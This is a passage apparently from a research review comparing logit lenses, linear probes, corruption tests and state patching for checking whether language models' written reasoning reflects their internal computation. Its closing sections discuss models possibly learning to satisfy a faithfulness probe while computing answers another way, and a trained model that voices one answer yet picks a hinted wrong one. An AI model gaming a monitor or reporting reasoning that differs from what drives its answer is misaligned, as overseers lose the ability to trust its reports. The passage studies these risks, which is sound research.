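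$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.9}{0.2 \times 0.9 + 0.8 \times 0.1} = 0.69$$

If a lens with the same error rates is also positive, the probability rises to 0.95, provided the lens's errors are independent of the probe's. The probability stays at 0.69 if the lens makes errors on exactly the same cases as the probe.

### The logit lens as a probe with fixed weights

For a choice between two answer tokens, the logit lens is itself a linear probe, except that nobody trains it. Let $u_{\text{yes}}$ and $u_{\text{no}}$ be the two tokens' rows in the output matrix, and let $g$ be the learned weights that many models apply to the entries as part of the rescaling. Dividing one probability by the other cancels the softmax's denominator, which leaves

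$$\log \frac{P(\text{yes})}{P(\text{no})} = \frac{w_{\text{lens}} \cdot h}{\text{rms}(h)}, \qquad w_{\text{lens}} = g \odot (u_{\text{yes}} - u_{\text{no}})$$

where $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry and $\text{rms}(h)$ is the root mean square of the hidden state's entries. Since $\text{rms}(h)$ is positive, the lens favours "yes" exactly when the weighted sum $w_{\text{lens}} \cdot h$ is positive.

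The cosine score that Cox and colleagues used has the same form, because it also divides a weighted sum by the length of the hidden state. Only the weights differ. Theirs came from the model's answers to 500 training questions and could differ between layers, while the lens's weights come from the output matrix and are the same at every layer. Logistic regression can also move its cutoff away from zero.

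The tuned lens first transforms the hidden state to $A_\ell h + b_\ell$, which changes the weights to $A_\ell^\top w_{\text{lens}}$ and adds a constant. Apart from the rescaling, it is also a linear probe. Its weights vary by layer, but they come from next-token predictions on ordinary text, not from answer labels.

A trained probe can therefore succeed where the lens detects nothing. Suppose hidden states have three entries, $g$ is 1 everywhere, and the output rows are (1, 1, 0) for "yes" and (−1, 1, 0) for "no". The lens's weights are then (2, 0, 0), so it ignores the third entry. That is exactly where this model keeps its answer:

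| Hidden state | Model's answer | Lens: probability of "yes" | Probe's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2, 2) | yes | 0.76 | 0.67 |
| (−1, 2, 2) | yes | 0.24 | 0.67 |
| (1, 2, −2) | no | 0.76 | −0.67 |
| (−1, 2, −2) | no | 0.24 | −0.67 |

The difference of means is (0, 0, 4). The probe's AUC is 1, and the lens's is 0.5. If the next layer adds the third entry to the first, the four states become (3, 2, 2), (1, 2, 2), (−1, 2, −2) and (−3, 2, −2), and the lens classifies all four correctly. So the model can use the answer, and the lens detects it one layer later than the probe. A tuned lens could learn to account for this addition, provided the layer also performs it on ordinary text.

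The lens fails here partly because it covers only two tokens. If the vocabulary also contained "impossible", with the row (0, 0, 1), that word would score 1.15 in the two "yes" states and −1.15 in the two "no" states. "Impossible" is among the top tokens for Cox and colleagues' Anachronisms direction, which may be an example of this.

A real vocabulary has far more tokens than a hidden state has entries, so the full list of scores will normally preserve every direction a linear probe could use. In practice, researchers look at only a few answer tokens or the top ten, which preserves much less. *What do your logits know?* (2026) notes that earlier probing work found information in hidden states beyond the next-token predictions, and examines how much of it remains after the projection into token scores.

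### Why linear readouts work

It isn't obvious that a weighted sum should find anything in a deep, non-linear network. Saurez, Lee and Har (2026), in *Why Linear Interpretability Works*, argue that the architecture makes it likely. Two parts of a transformer apply a fixed matrix to hidden states: the output matrix, and the matrices with which each attention head copies information from one position to another. Let $W$ be either of these. If some weighting $\varphi$ of its outputs gives the value of a feature, such as whether the text is about France, then

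$$\varphi^\top W h = w_f \cdot h, \qquad w_f = W^\top \varphi$$

Two texts that express the same value must give the same $w_f \cdot h$, so their hidden states can differ only in directions perpendicular to $w_f$. Because $w_f$ depends on the matrix and the feature but not on the text, the same direction works for every text, including "the country of the Eiffel Tower", which doesn't name France.

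The theorem assumes that one of these matrices can read the features, which is much of what a sceptic would question. It doesn't show that a model's future answer, or a step it hasn't written, is such a feature. Saurez and colleagues also exclude information that the model uses only through non-linear gating, such as the calculation of attention weights.

The theory still helps compare the tools, because what they can detect depends on which matrix reads the feature. If the output matrix reads it, some combination of token scores will reveal the feature. If an attention matrix in a later layer reads it, the feature's direction need not resemble the row of any answer token, so a probe could find a feature that a lens checking only those tokens could miss. This is an inference from the theorem; the paper did not measure it.

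A model without a linear readout can evidently hold information that a linear probe mostly misses. Saurez and colleagues trained a small transformer to do division modulo 97, but replaced its output matrix with a non-linear network. The model reached about 95% accuracy, while a linear probe on the same hidden states reached only about 20%. In some training runs, the model happened to arrange the numbers in a circle, and in those runs the linear probe also succeeded.

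The paper also suggests a third way to choose a probe's weights, which is to use the model's internal vector for a word such as "France" as the direction, rather than fitting labels or using the output matrix. With LLaMA3-8B, this method identified which of five countries a description referred to 83% of the time. That figure is for the best single attention head, so some of it is due to luck in selecting the best of many heads.

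### Four possible outcomes

When a probe and a lens look for the same thing in the same hidden state, each combination of results has several explanations:

| Probe | Lens | Possible explanations | Next check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Positive | The information is present in a form close to the output; or both tools detect the next word or a word from the prompt | Repeat where the next word differs from the answer, and on prompts that mention the word for another reason |
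| Positive | Negative | The information lies along a direction the chosen tokens miss; or the probe relies on simple cues or did part of the task itself | Run a text-only baseline and a control task, then look at more tokens and later layers |
| Negative | Positive | The probe trained badly or looked at the wrong layer; or the lens's cutoff is too loose | Test the lens's weights as a probe, and count how often irrelevant words pass the cutoff |
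| Negative | Negative | The information is absent, elsewhere, or in a form that neither tool can read | Run a positive control for each tool |

Agreement between two tools is least informative when they work in similar ways. Li and colleagues used the logit lens for their step-by-step comparison and checked its results with two other tools. One of them, the tuned lens, gave the same yes/no result at least 99.2% of the time in four combinations of model and benchmark. Both lenses end with the same output matrix, so their agreement is more informative about the tuned lens's correction than about the model.

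Patchscopes, which has the model describe a hidden state in words, agreed with the logit lens on only 75.6% of steps in the middle layers and 74.7% in the final layer. Only the logit lens was positive in 0.0% and 1.5% of steps, respectively, so in nearly all the disagreements only Patchscopes was positive. Li and colleagues conclude that the logit lens is conservative, which is consistent with these results, but Patchscopes could also have produced false alarms.

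Arithmetic provides a clear example of a probe finding information that the lens misses. Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Addition*, had Qwen3-4B add three ten-digit numbers and trained small probes on the hidden state before each digit of the sum. At the last layer, the logit lens reproduces the model's output, so when the model is about to write a wrong digit, the lens shows that same digit. A small neural network given the same states predicted the right digit in 31.7% of these cases. Replacing the model's digits with the network's predictions raised accuracy per digit from 86.3% to 89.1%.

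This doesn't prove that the model "knew" the right digits. A non-linear probe can learn to correct typical mistakes, and 93% of the model's errors at the examined position were off by one. The probes found almost nothing until layer 24 of 36, where their accuracy suddenly jumped, while the logit lens showed the digits only from about layer 30. Because these probes were also non-linear, we can't attribute the whole six-layer difference to the direction in which the model stores the digits.

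*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) measures this kind of difference as the "probe gap", the accuracy gained by adding a trained non-linear correction before the output matrix. The paper interprets a large gap as a sign of non-linear encoding, but a trained linear correction might close the gap just as well. In the three-entry example, the gap would be 50 percentage points, even though the answer lies along a straight line. Running an ordinary linear probe as well would distinguish the two explanations.

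The reverse result, a positive lens and a negative probe, should be rare for a choice between two tokens at one layer. A linear probe can learn the same weights the lens uses, so if it does clearly worse, the fitting probably failed. The usual causes would be too few examples or a label that doesn't match what the lens measures. Using different layers or cutoffs for the two methods can also produce this result, even if they don't really conflict on any particular hidden state.

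In *Steerable but Not Decodable*, Nadaf (2026) found cases where both tools fail. Nadaf tested six models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on 12 simple tasks, such as giving a word's plural or antonym. For each task, Nadaf calculated how the hidden state changes when the prompt includes 15 worked examples, then added that difference to the hidden state for prompts without examples. In 10 of the 72 combinations of task and model, this made the model do the task, although the logit lens didn't find the answer at any layer of the unsteered model. A small neural network, used as a probe, recovered the answer in five of those ten and failed in the other five.

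The simplest explanation for those five may be that the model never worked out the answer in the runs Nadaf used for the lens, since those runs didn't include the added vector. The scoring also differed. Steering usually got credit if the answer appeared anywhere in the first five tokens of output, while the lens had to find the answer's first token immediately.

The study shows why probes need control tasks. On questions about object colours, the neural network ranked the right answer in its top ten more than 82% of the time in six cases, but the control task showed that it was mostly relying on how common each colour was.

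### Agreement on two-hop questions

Hong and colleagues provide the most direct comparison for written reasoning. They repeated their search for linking entities in two-hop questions with a tuned lens trained on about 65 million tokens of general text. They looked for the same first tokens at the same two positions as with the probe, but at every layer instead of one. They counted an entity as found if its first token was among the lens's top 100 at any layer.

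The two tools gave the same result on 85.8% to 92.3% of responses. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that most of these agreements are cases where neither tool found the entity. The table compares this agreement with that of a tool that always answers "no". The last three columns are calculated from Hong and colleagues' main results.

| Model | Agreement of probe and lens | Probe finds the entity | Agreement of "always no" | Difference |
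|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 85.8% | 29.7% | 70.3% | 15.5 points |
| Qwen3-8B | 92.3% | 11.2% | 88.8% | 3.5 points |
| Gemma 2 9B | 90.2% | 16.4% | 83.6% | 6.6 points |

The highest agreement is thus the least informative. For Qwen, the lens agreed with the probe only 3.5 points more often than a tool that ignores the model would. This difference is also a lower limit on how often the probe and the lens both found the entity. They both found it in at least 3.5% of Qwen's responses, so the lens confirmed at least 31% of the probe's detections. The paper doesn't break down the disagreements, so the lens could have confirmed all of them.

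These calculations are approximate because the agreement rates come from the best of three runs, while the main results are averages. This difference may also explain why the appendix's range of 11–21% for the probe's detections doesn't fit Llama. If Llama's share was 21% in the run used for the comparison, "always no" would score 79%, and the difference would shrink to about 7 points.

High agreement also didn't lead to similar conclusions about faithfulness. Hong and colleagues calculated their alignment score with each tool, first for the original models and then after fine-tuning them on their own responses in which the text matched the probe:

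| Model | Probe, before | Probe, after | Lens, before | Lens, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.467 | 0.587 | 0.513 | 0.587 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.511 | 0.712 | 0.390 | 0.484 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.448 | 0.689 | 0.450 | 0.516 |

Before fine-tuning, Qwen had the best probe score of the three models (0.511) and the worst lens score (0.390), even though the two tools agreed on 92% of its responses.

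One possible reason is that the score depends heavily on a small number of positives. Both the probe and the text indicated the entity in 11.1% of Qwen's responses. If the lens missed it in about 7 of every 11 of these responses, the score would fall to 0.39, but the tools would still agree on about 93% of all responses.

The scoring rule could also explain the lower score, because the tool also has to look for any wrong entity that a chain names. If the lens missed these wrong entities in about 16% of responses, the score would again fall to 0.39, but the agreement rate wouldn't change because it covers only the correct entity. The published figures can't show which explanation is right, but in both, the lens finds fewer of the entities that the chains name.

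After fine-tuning, the lens's scores rose too, which Hong and colleagues take as evidence that the improvement isn't specific to the probe. The lens played no part in choosing the training responses, so this is a sensible test. But the gains were only 27% to 62% as large as the probe's. (With another training method, DPO, they were larger for Llama and similar for Qwen.)

Both tools could also show some of the same gain without agreeing about any individual entity. On two-hop questions, the most common change after training was from a chain that named an undetected entity to one where both labels were "no". That change raises the score with any tool that usually answers "no". Even a tool that always answered "no" would give Qwen a score of 0.315 before training, and 0.375 if the share of chains with a positive text label fell from 54% to 40%.

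The other two tasks used different second tools, and neither was independent of the first. For hints, Hong and colleagues compared the probe with whether the answer had switched to the hinted option, and found 93–96% agreement. They point out that they trained the probe to predict this behaviour. For multiplication, they compared the corruption test with a measure of whether the model attends to its partial products. They based this measure on the attention heads that best matched the corruption test on training data. Even so, the two agreed on only 65.3% of Qwen's responses, slightly below the 66.3% agreement that always answering "yes" would have given.

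### A model that reasons without words

Some experimental models replace the written chain of thought with a series of vectors. These models are a good test for decoding tools because researchers know what each step should contain, even though there is no text to compare with the hidden states. Liang and Pan (2026) studied one such design, CODI, in *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?*. During training, the model learns both to write out its steps and to answer after six "latent" steps, which are vectors it feeds back to itself without producing words.

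Their main model was tiny, with three layers. Its task was to start with a number, multiply by the next one, add 1, keep the remainder after division by 50, and repeat. For the inputs 6, 9 and 4:

$$s_2 = 6 \times 9 + 1 = 55 \equiv 5, \qquad s_3 = 5 \times 4 + 1 = 21$$

The intermediate result is 5 and the answer is 21. Liang and Pan looked for the intermediate result with both tools. The logit lens gave it an average probability between 0.36 and 0.71 at each of the six latent steps. Linear probes, trained separately for each position and layer, identified it with accuracy approaching 100%, compared with 2% for guessing. The probes couldn't identify the last input, 4, at the latent steps, but did so with about 85% accuracy at the position where the model gives its answer. The lens's figures are averages over all layers, so its lower numbers don't mean it found less.

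This is much better evidence of agreement than the two-hop results, because both tools gave positive results on a question with 50 possible answers. The conditions also suited both tools, since each number was a single token and the model had learned to write the same intermediate results with the same output matrix.

They then tested whether the model used the intermediate result at each position. In one test, they swapped in the hidden state from another problem that had the same last input but a different intermediate result, and counted how often the model gave the other problem's answer. In a second test, they stopped the answer position from attending to the thinking section, except for one place at a time:

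| Position | Swap produces the other answer | Accuracy with only this position available |
|---|---|---|
| Marker before the latent steps | 90.1% | 4.9% |
| Step 1 | 80.1% | 87% |
| Step 2 | 71.5% | 97% |
| Step 5 | 0.5% | 47% |
| Step 6 | 0% | 28% |

At step 6, the probe and the vocabulary lens both still found the intermediate result, but swapping it changed nothing. A second decoder doesn't help here, because neither tool measures whether the model uses the information.

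However, the model can still use the information at steps 5 and 6. When it had only that information, accuracy was 47% and 28% respectively, compared with 3.8% when the whole section was unavailable. The likely explanation is that the model holds several copies of the information. Changing an early copy also changes the later ones, but changing only a late copy leaves the earlier ones for the answer to use. This is compatible with Liang and Pan's conclusion that the later positions are no longer the main route to the answer.

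On problems with four or more calculations, the lens and the probes both found only the last one or two intermediate results. Their shared failure to find earlier ones is worth taking seriously because a model can often get the right answer without keeping track of the early steps. Of the 49 possible multipliers, 29 share a factor with 50, and multiplying by any of them discards information. For example, multiplying by 10 leaves only five possible remainders after division by 50: 0, 10, 20, 30 and 40.

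A prime number such as 41 removes this shortcut, because no multiplication discards information. The model's accuracy then dropped sharply, and the logit lens no longer found even the last intermediate result. The mathematics and the model's behaviour both support what the tools suggest. But the models were small and the problems artificial, and Liang and Pan caution that other designs for reasoning without text may work differently.

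### When a second tool adds evidence

Five conditions would make a probe and a lens more useful together than either alone. They are inferences from the results above, and nobody seems to have tested them as a set.

1. The tools should get their weights from different sources. A probe trained on answers and a lens trained on ordinary text meet this condition. Two lenses with the same output matrix don't, nor does a probe paired with the behaviour it was trained to predict. Different sources don't guarantee unrelated errors, so it still helps to examine the cases where both tools are wrong.

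2. The content should have a distinctive first token. The probe and the tuned lens in the two-hop study both looked for the first token of a name, so "Justin" could mislead them in the same way. A probe could instead learn to distinguish whole names, and the test could include pairs of people who share a first name.

3. The positions should not come just before the model writes the content. Han and colleagues showed how well a probe can score there by detecting only the next mention. One of the two positions in the two-hop study is close to this. In "The spouse of Hailey Bieber is Justin Bieber", the tools look at the end of "Hailey Bieber", and "Justin" comes two words later. Hong and colleagues counted a detection at either position, so their agreement rates don't show how often the tools agreed before the chain began.

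4. The researcher should fix the layers, positions and cutoffs in advance, and give both tools a similar number of chances. The two-hop lens could find an entity in any of Llama's 32 layers at two positions, with 100 places in each. That makes 6,400 places in a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, so even a randomly chosen token could pass up to 5% of the time. A common first name would probably pass more often. The useful figure to report is how many of one tool's detections the other confirms, along with how often each detects an entity that has nothing to do with the question.

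5. Each tool needs its own positive control. For two-hop questions, the natural choice is one-hop questions that the model answers correctly, such as who Hailey Bieber's spouse is, because the model must recall the entity there. A planted signal is less neutral. If the researcher adds the difference between two output rows to the hidden states, the logit lens is bound to find it once it is strong enough. If the signal lies along the third entry in the earlier example, only the probe can find it. A planted control therefore shows that a tool can detect that particular signal, and a fair comparison needs at least one signal that neither tool's weights helped to define.

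## Testing whether the decoded information drives the answer

A probe and a logit lens can both find an answer in a hidden state that has no effect on what the model says. Suppose a middle-layer state has two entries that both hold the answer, so the state is (2, 2) for "yes" and (−2, −2) for "no". Later layers replace the second entry with a copy of the first, and the output matrix then reads only the second entry. A difference-of-means probe on the middle-layer state separates the two answers perfectly. The logit lens also gets both right, because it applies the output matrix before later layers overwrite the second entry.

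Changing (2, 2) to (2, −2) switches the lens to "no", but the model still answers "yes". Changing it to (−2, 2) instead leaves the lens at "yes" but switches the model's answer to "no". Reading the original states can't show which entry affects the answer. Finding out requires an intervention, such as the steering by Cox and colleagues or the state swaps by Han and colleagues, and different interventions test slightly different things.

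### Removing a direction

Elazar and colleagues introduced amnesic probing in 2021. They train a probe, delete from the hidden state whatever the probe reads, and let the model carry on. For a probe with weights $w$, the deletion is a projection:

$$h' = h - \frac{w \cdot h}{\lVert w \rVert^2}\, w$$

Afterwards $w \cdot h' = 0$ for every input, so the probe always gives the same output. In the two-entry example, the probe's direction is (4, 4), and deleting it turns (2, 2) into (0, 0), which removes the model's answer. Deleting the direction that the lens reads, (0, 1), instead leaves (2, 0), and the model still outputs "yes".

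One deletion is often not enough, because a new probe may find the same information along another direction. Elazar and colleagues therefore repeat the process until new probes fail to find it. They also delete an equal number of random directions, to measure how much damage any deletion does. In tests on BERT, an older language model, they found that a probe's accuracy for a property did not predict how much the model's performance fell when that property was deleted.

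The obvious test for written reasoning would be to delete an answer probe's direction at the end of the prompt and see whether the final answers change. Either result would be hard to interpret. If the answers stay the same, the model may not have used the information, or it may have retrieved a copy from another token, as Liang and Pan's models probably did. If the answers change, the deletion may have removed more than the answer. In the example of the soldier with the iPhone, a probe for "yes" could mostly be detecting the clash between two eras, and deleting its direction would then remove a fact that the model needs for honest step-by-step reasoning.

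### Corrupting a step and measuring confidence

The corruption tests by Lanham and colleagues recorded only whether the answer changed. *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, by Ye and colleagues, measures how far the model's confidence falls. They alter one step, delete everything after it, and compare the score of the right answer with the score of its best rival:

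$$m = \frac{\text{score of right answer} - \text{score of best rival}}{S}, \qquad \text{drop} = 100 \times \frac{m_{\text{clean}} - m_{\text{corrupt}}}{|m_{\text{clean}}|}$$

$S$ is the typical spread of the model's scores across its vocabulary. Suppose that after the intact pen calculation, "9" scores 14 and its best rival scores 8, with $S = 3$. The clean margin is 2. If changing "three packs" to "four packs" leaves "9" at 11 and its rival at 9.5, the margin is 0.5 and the drop is 75. A drop above 100 means the rival overtook the right answer, and a negative drop means the corruption widened the margin.

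Dividing by the clean margin puts different models on a common scale. Ye and colleagues attribute this to $S$, but $S$ appears in both margins and cancels, so the drop is 75 with or without it. The division also produces very large drops when the clean margin is small. A question with a clean margin of 0.02 and a corrupted margin of −0.98 contributes a drop of 5,000. The study excludes only margins below a millionth, so a few questions with tiny clean margins could dominate an average.

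They tested three open models on 100 examples per task. PrOntoQA asks whether made-up creatures belong to made-up classes, and the bracket task asks which closing bracket comes next in a sequence. These are the average drops:

| Task | Llama 3.1 8B | DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 96.7 | 96.1 | 61.5 |
| PrOntoQA | 20.6 | 84.3 | −52.5 |
| Brackets | 3.0 | 9.5 | 12.5 |

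(The paper's text swaps Llama and DeepSeek on PrOntoQA, but both of its results tables agree with the figures here. An appendix gives slightly lower values for the same two models on brackets.)

Gemma answered 99% of the PrOntoQA questions correctly. Its −52.5 is striking because it means the margin grew by about half when a step was false. Ye and colleagues call this "anti-faithful", meaning that the model already has its answer and the chain interferes with it.

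That may be right, but the corrupted chains also omit everything after the false step, and the gain could come from the missing text. The kind of corruption may matter too. A typical one changes "Every wumpus is a zumpus" to "No wumpus is a zumpus", and in the paper's sample question the right answer is "False". A negated rule gives the model no reason to switch to "True" there, and may even push it further towards "False". Negation can't always have this effect, because DeepSeek's confidence fell sharply on the same task. Separating Gemma's results for questions whose right answer is "True" from those whose right answer is "False" would show how much of the −52.5 the negation explains.

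### A task with 0% accuracy

In the same study's bracket task, Gemma appears to hold information that it doesn't use. Each written step reports how many brackets are still open, for example "Seen '{', stack depth is 2". A linear probe on Gemma's hidden states at the ends of these steps recovered the depth with 82.0% accuracy, but Gemma's accuracy on the task was 0.0%.

The probe may only be recovering the number just written in the step. Depth, the number of open brackets, also doesn't determine the answer, because the correct closing bracket depends on which kind is open.

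The 0% score is also suspicious because there are only a few kinds of bracket, so even a model that guessed should get some questions right. Ye and colleagues limited output on this task to ten tokens, and a model that starts with a phrase like "The next closing bracket in the sequence is" would run out before answering. This formatting failure would produce a score of 0% even if the model had worked out the right answers.

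The bracket result also seems inconsistent with the study's own rules. Ye and colleagues state that all their confidence drops come from examples the model answered correctly with the clean chain. If Gemma answered none correctly, it should have no score for brackets, yet the paper reports 12.5. They may have judged correctness for the drops from the next-token scores after a finished chain, but measured accuracy from the text the model generated. In that case Gemma could pick the right bracket at least some of the time, and the supposed gap between the information in the model and its answers would mostly reflect output format.

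The restriction to correct answers probably also explains why all three models show 100% accuracy on GSM8K. Mehrafarin and Konstas measured 85% for the same Llama model. The drops therefore apply only to questions the models can already solve, and do not show how the models use their chains when they answer incorrectly.

### The claimed reasoning horizon

Ye and colleagues also report a "reasoning horizon" at 70–85% of the chain, after which further steps contribute little or do harm. They define it as the step whose corruption causes the largest average drop, leaving out the first step. Here are the positions from their results, with the percentages worked out:

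| Task | Llama | DeepSeek | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (8 steps) | 6 (75%) | 5 (63%) | 6 (75%) |
| Brackets (12 steps) | 11 (92%) | 11 (92%) | 9 (75%) |
| PrOntoQA (16 steps) | 16 (100%) | 16 (100%) | 11 (69%) |

Only three of the nine fall between 70% and 85%. For two of them, the horizon is the last step, so there are no later steps to cut. Some step always has the largest effect, so finding that step is not evidence of a turning point. The same is true of the commitment boundary that Scalena and colleagues measured.

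The paper acknowledges a second explanation for a small drop late in the chain. Corrupting step 7 leaves steps 1 to 6 intact, and the model may be able to produce the answer from those even if it normally relies on step 7.

### Steps that look important and steps that matter

Corruption puts text in front of a model that it would never have written. *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, by Du and colleagues, avoids this by leaving the chain alone and rerunning the model from different points in it. They cut the chain before and after a step, let the model finish many times from each cut, and count how often it reaches its original answer:

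$$A_t = P(\text{same answer} \mid \text{text up to and including step } t) - P(\text{same answer} \mid \text{text before step } t)$$

This quantity is the step's advantage, a term from reinforcement learning. In one geometry solution, the model wrote two very similar doubts about its own work. The first had no effect on the probability of its final answer, but the second, in which it found a sign error in a point's coordinates, raised that probability from about 52% to 94%.

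With 50 reruns per cut, the estimates are noisy. The difference between two estimates has a standard error of 0.1 when the true probability is near a half. Du and colleagues therefore looked for lasting jumps in the probability along the whole chain, and called a step consequential only if they were at least 95% sure that it moved the probability by more than 0.1. In the smallest model they tested, Qwen3-1.7B without thinking mode, about 2% of steps in maths solutions were consequential.

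They then asked other language models to pick out those steps from the text. A perfect judge could not score perfectly, because the labels are noisy, so they estimated how well one could do by checking half of the reruns against the other half. The best judge scored about a ninth of this ceiling on the main test questions. Models fine-tuned for the job did better, but only on some chains. The score here is the area under the precision-recall curve, for which guessing gives about 0.02:

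| Chains ending in | Fine-tuned models | Noise ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| A wrong answer | 0.28–0.30 | about 0.6 |
| A right answer | 0.065–0.10 | 0.51–0.64 |

Du and colleagues suggest that the consequential step may be easier to spot in wrong solutions partly because it is often the one that announces the answer. On correct solutions, a reader of the text mostly can't tell which steps made the difference. Training a probe on the solving model's hidden states with the same labels would show whether those states contain the information missing from the text.

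A step can have a low advantage even if the model used it. Du and colleagues describe a strong model evaluating a logical expression. It gets the right answer from any starting point, so every step has zero advantage, including those the answer logically requires. Similarly, if a model always writes "three packs" in the pen problem and always ends at £9, writing "three packs" does not change the probability of any answer, even if the model multiplies by the three it wrote.

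For this reason, one of the paper's conclusions is too strong. In thinking mode, the share of responses with a high chance of success from the first step rose from 24% to 61%, which Du and colleagues interpret as more problems being "effectively solved before the response begins". But each rerun included all of the remaining reasoning. A high chance of success at the start shows that the model reliably solves the problem, but it may need every step to do so.

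The measure is more informative when compared across conditions. Du and colleagues gave Qwen3-1.7B, in thinking mode, 100 personal anecdotes in which readers had judged the author to be in the wrong. Without a hint, 58% of responses contained a consequential step. With a hint that the author was not in the wrong, only 15% did, and the model agreed with the hint 95% of the time. The hint had determined the answer before any step could, including the steps that mentioned the hint, so a test that checks only whether the reasoning acknowledges the hint would not have detected this.

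### Moving a state into another run

Patching tests what a given hidden state can make the model do. In the experiment introduced earlier, Mehrafarin and Konstas copied states from a chain of thought into a run of the same question without reasoning. Each copied state replaced the last state of a prompt that asked only for the answer. They called a copied state "recovering" if the model then answered correctly.

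Across 25 tasks, 17% of the reasoning states were recovering for Llama 3.1 8B and 28% for Qwen 2.5 7B. For comparison, the direct-answer run without a patch was right 46% of the time for Llama and 52% for Qwen, so a randomly chosen patch usually does harm. The model uses a state from the middle of a chain to predict the next word of that chain, so the patched run probably often continues with a fragment of reasoning and never reaches an answer, which Mehrafarin and Konstas count as a failure.

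On arithmetic, by contrast, patching recovered the answer more often than direct prompting did. For Llama on GSM8K, 26% of patches recovered the answer, while 9% of direct answers were right. On a set of multistep sums, the rates were 11% and 0.4%. The states therefore supply something that the direct prompt lacks.

The information a patch transfers need not be the answer. The patched runs could generate up to 400 tokens, which is enough to work through the problem from scratch, so some patches may only have caused the model to start writing out steps. States from early in the chain succeeded more often, which supports this explanation, because later states should do better if patching worked by transferring a finished result.

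*When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States* (Mehrafarin, Parekh and Konstas, 2026), an earlier study of GSM8K, reported that for almost every question, at least one patch produced the right answer, even when the original chain had ended in a wrong one. But a chain has well over a hundred tokens, so each question gets many attempts. When the researchers replaced the states used in successful patches with random vectors of the same size, 20.7% of those patches still worked. The content of the state therefore matters for most successful patches, but for about a fifth of them, a random disturbance was enough.

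The probes that Mehrafarin and Konstas trained to predict which states would be recovering did nearly as well for Qwen (an average AUC of 0.80) as for Llama. The label is unusual because it records the effect of an intervention rather than a word in the text or the model's answer. The controls for position don't rule out that the probes rely on question difficulty. Easy questions presumably have more recovering states, so a probe that recognised easy questions would score well on new questions. The shuffled control can't rule this out, because it removes the link between difficulty and recovering states along with everything else specific to a question. Calculating the AUC separately within each question would rule it out.

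### Directions built from successful patches

There is better evidence that states from the same question differ in a way that matters. For each question, Mehrafarin and Konstas averaged the recovering states and, separately, the failed ones. They then rotated the last state of the direct-answer prompt to point along one of these averages, or along a combination of the two, and let the model answer:

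| Direction of the last prompt state | Llama accuracy | Qwen accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 46% | 52% |
| Average of recovering states | 80% | 82% |
| Recovering average minus half the failed average | 85% | 86% |
| Average of failed states | 9% | 16% |
| Third row's direction, averaged over the whole task | 46% | 50% |

For Llama, the two averages for a question are only about 27 degrees apart, yet one gives 80% and the other 9%. Difficulty can't explain this difference, since both averages come from the same chain.

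The best direction also beats full written reasoning (69% for Llama and 77% for Qwen) with about a tenth of the tokens. The paper concludes that the chain of thought is not the shortest route to the answer. The comparison is unfair, because the researchers needed the correct answer to build the direction. They tested every state in the chain, kept those that led to the correct answer in that run, and put their average back into the same run, so its success is unsurprising. Methods that don't use the correct answer have helped little so far. A direction shared across a task left accuracy about the same, as did a model trained to predict the direction from the prompt.

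A useful control would be to build a direction from the states that lead to one particular wrong answer. If the model then gave that wrong answer just as reliably, the directions would be carrying answers. If it did not, they would be more like instructions for solving the problem, as Mehrafarin and Konstas describe them. Their examples give some support to each interpretation. On yes/no logic questions, Llama answered within about three tokens, while on GSM8K it first wrote a short calculation, averaging 39 tokens.

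Patching in this direction shows what a state can do in a different run. To test whether it did the same in its own run, researchers have to disturb the state where it originally occurred, as Kudo and colleagues did with the written steps of their arithmetic problems.

### Training a model to agree with its probe

If a probe can detect a mismatch between the text and the hidden states, a developer could train the model to remove it. Hong and colleagues tried this with the three tasks and three models from their alignment measure. For two of their training methods, a response $y$ earned a reward for being correct and another for matching its probe:

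$$r(y) = r_{\text{correct}}(y) + \lambda\,\mathbf{1}[\text{text label} = \text{internal label}], \qquad \lambda = 1$$

DPO trains the model on pairs of better and worse responses. GRPO is a form of reinforcement learning that compares each response with the average of its group. Rejection sampling fine-tunes the model on matching responses, as described earlier, whether or not their answers are right.

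On two-hop questions, rejection sampling worked best, with the gains reported earlier. These are the results of the best method for each model on the other two tasks:

| Model | Hints, score | Multiplication, score | Multiplication, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.595 → 0.689 | 0.587 → 0.692 | 34.7% → 46.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.586 → 0.707 | 0.590 → 0.678 | 76.3% → 84.7% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.574 → 0.729 | 0.759 → 0.870 | 62.9% → 78.8% |

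GRPO gave the smallest gains overall and lowered Llama's multiplication score. Training on two-hop questions also improved the scores for hints, and training on hints improved the scores for two-hop questions, but neither improved the scores for multiplication. For Qwen in thinking mode, the gains on hints were much smaller, at about 0.04 to 0.05.

A higher score can come from different changes. In Qwen's multiplication, the most common shift was from a coherent sum that ignored the partial products to one that used them. With hints, the most common shift was from mentioning a hint that had no detectable influence to not mentioning it. That second shift makes the text match the probe, but it reveals no hidden influence and could even make the model less open. In the lemon question, Qwen explained why the suggested price was wrong, and this reward would teach it to leave that explanation out.

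In a more worrying example from the paper, a question about preschoolers' forward rolls came with a hint pointing to a wrong option. The original Llama didn't mention the hint and answered correctly. After training, the model mentioned the hint, wrote that a different option was right, and then chose the hinted one. Its answer changed from right to wrong, though Hong and colleagues present this as a change in how the model reports. They report the trained models' accuracy on this task only for questions without hints, so it can't show how often this happened.

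### Did the models learn to satisfy the probe?

Rewarding agreement with a probe creates an obvious loophole. The model could learn to produce hidden states that the probe reads as "following the procedure" and continue to compute the answer some other way. Hong and colleagues tested for this with interventions before and after training. They changed the partial products in multiplication, removed the hint, or made the linking-entity swap described earlier, and counted how often the output changed. The table covers the cases whose labels had moved towards agreement, averaged over the three models:

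| Task | Output changed, before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Multiplication | 29.0% | 72.0% |
| Two-hop questions | 61.2% | 64.5% |
| Hints | 59.5% | 62.7% |

They conclude that training changed how the models multiply, and on the other two tasks changed only what they report.

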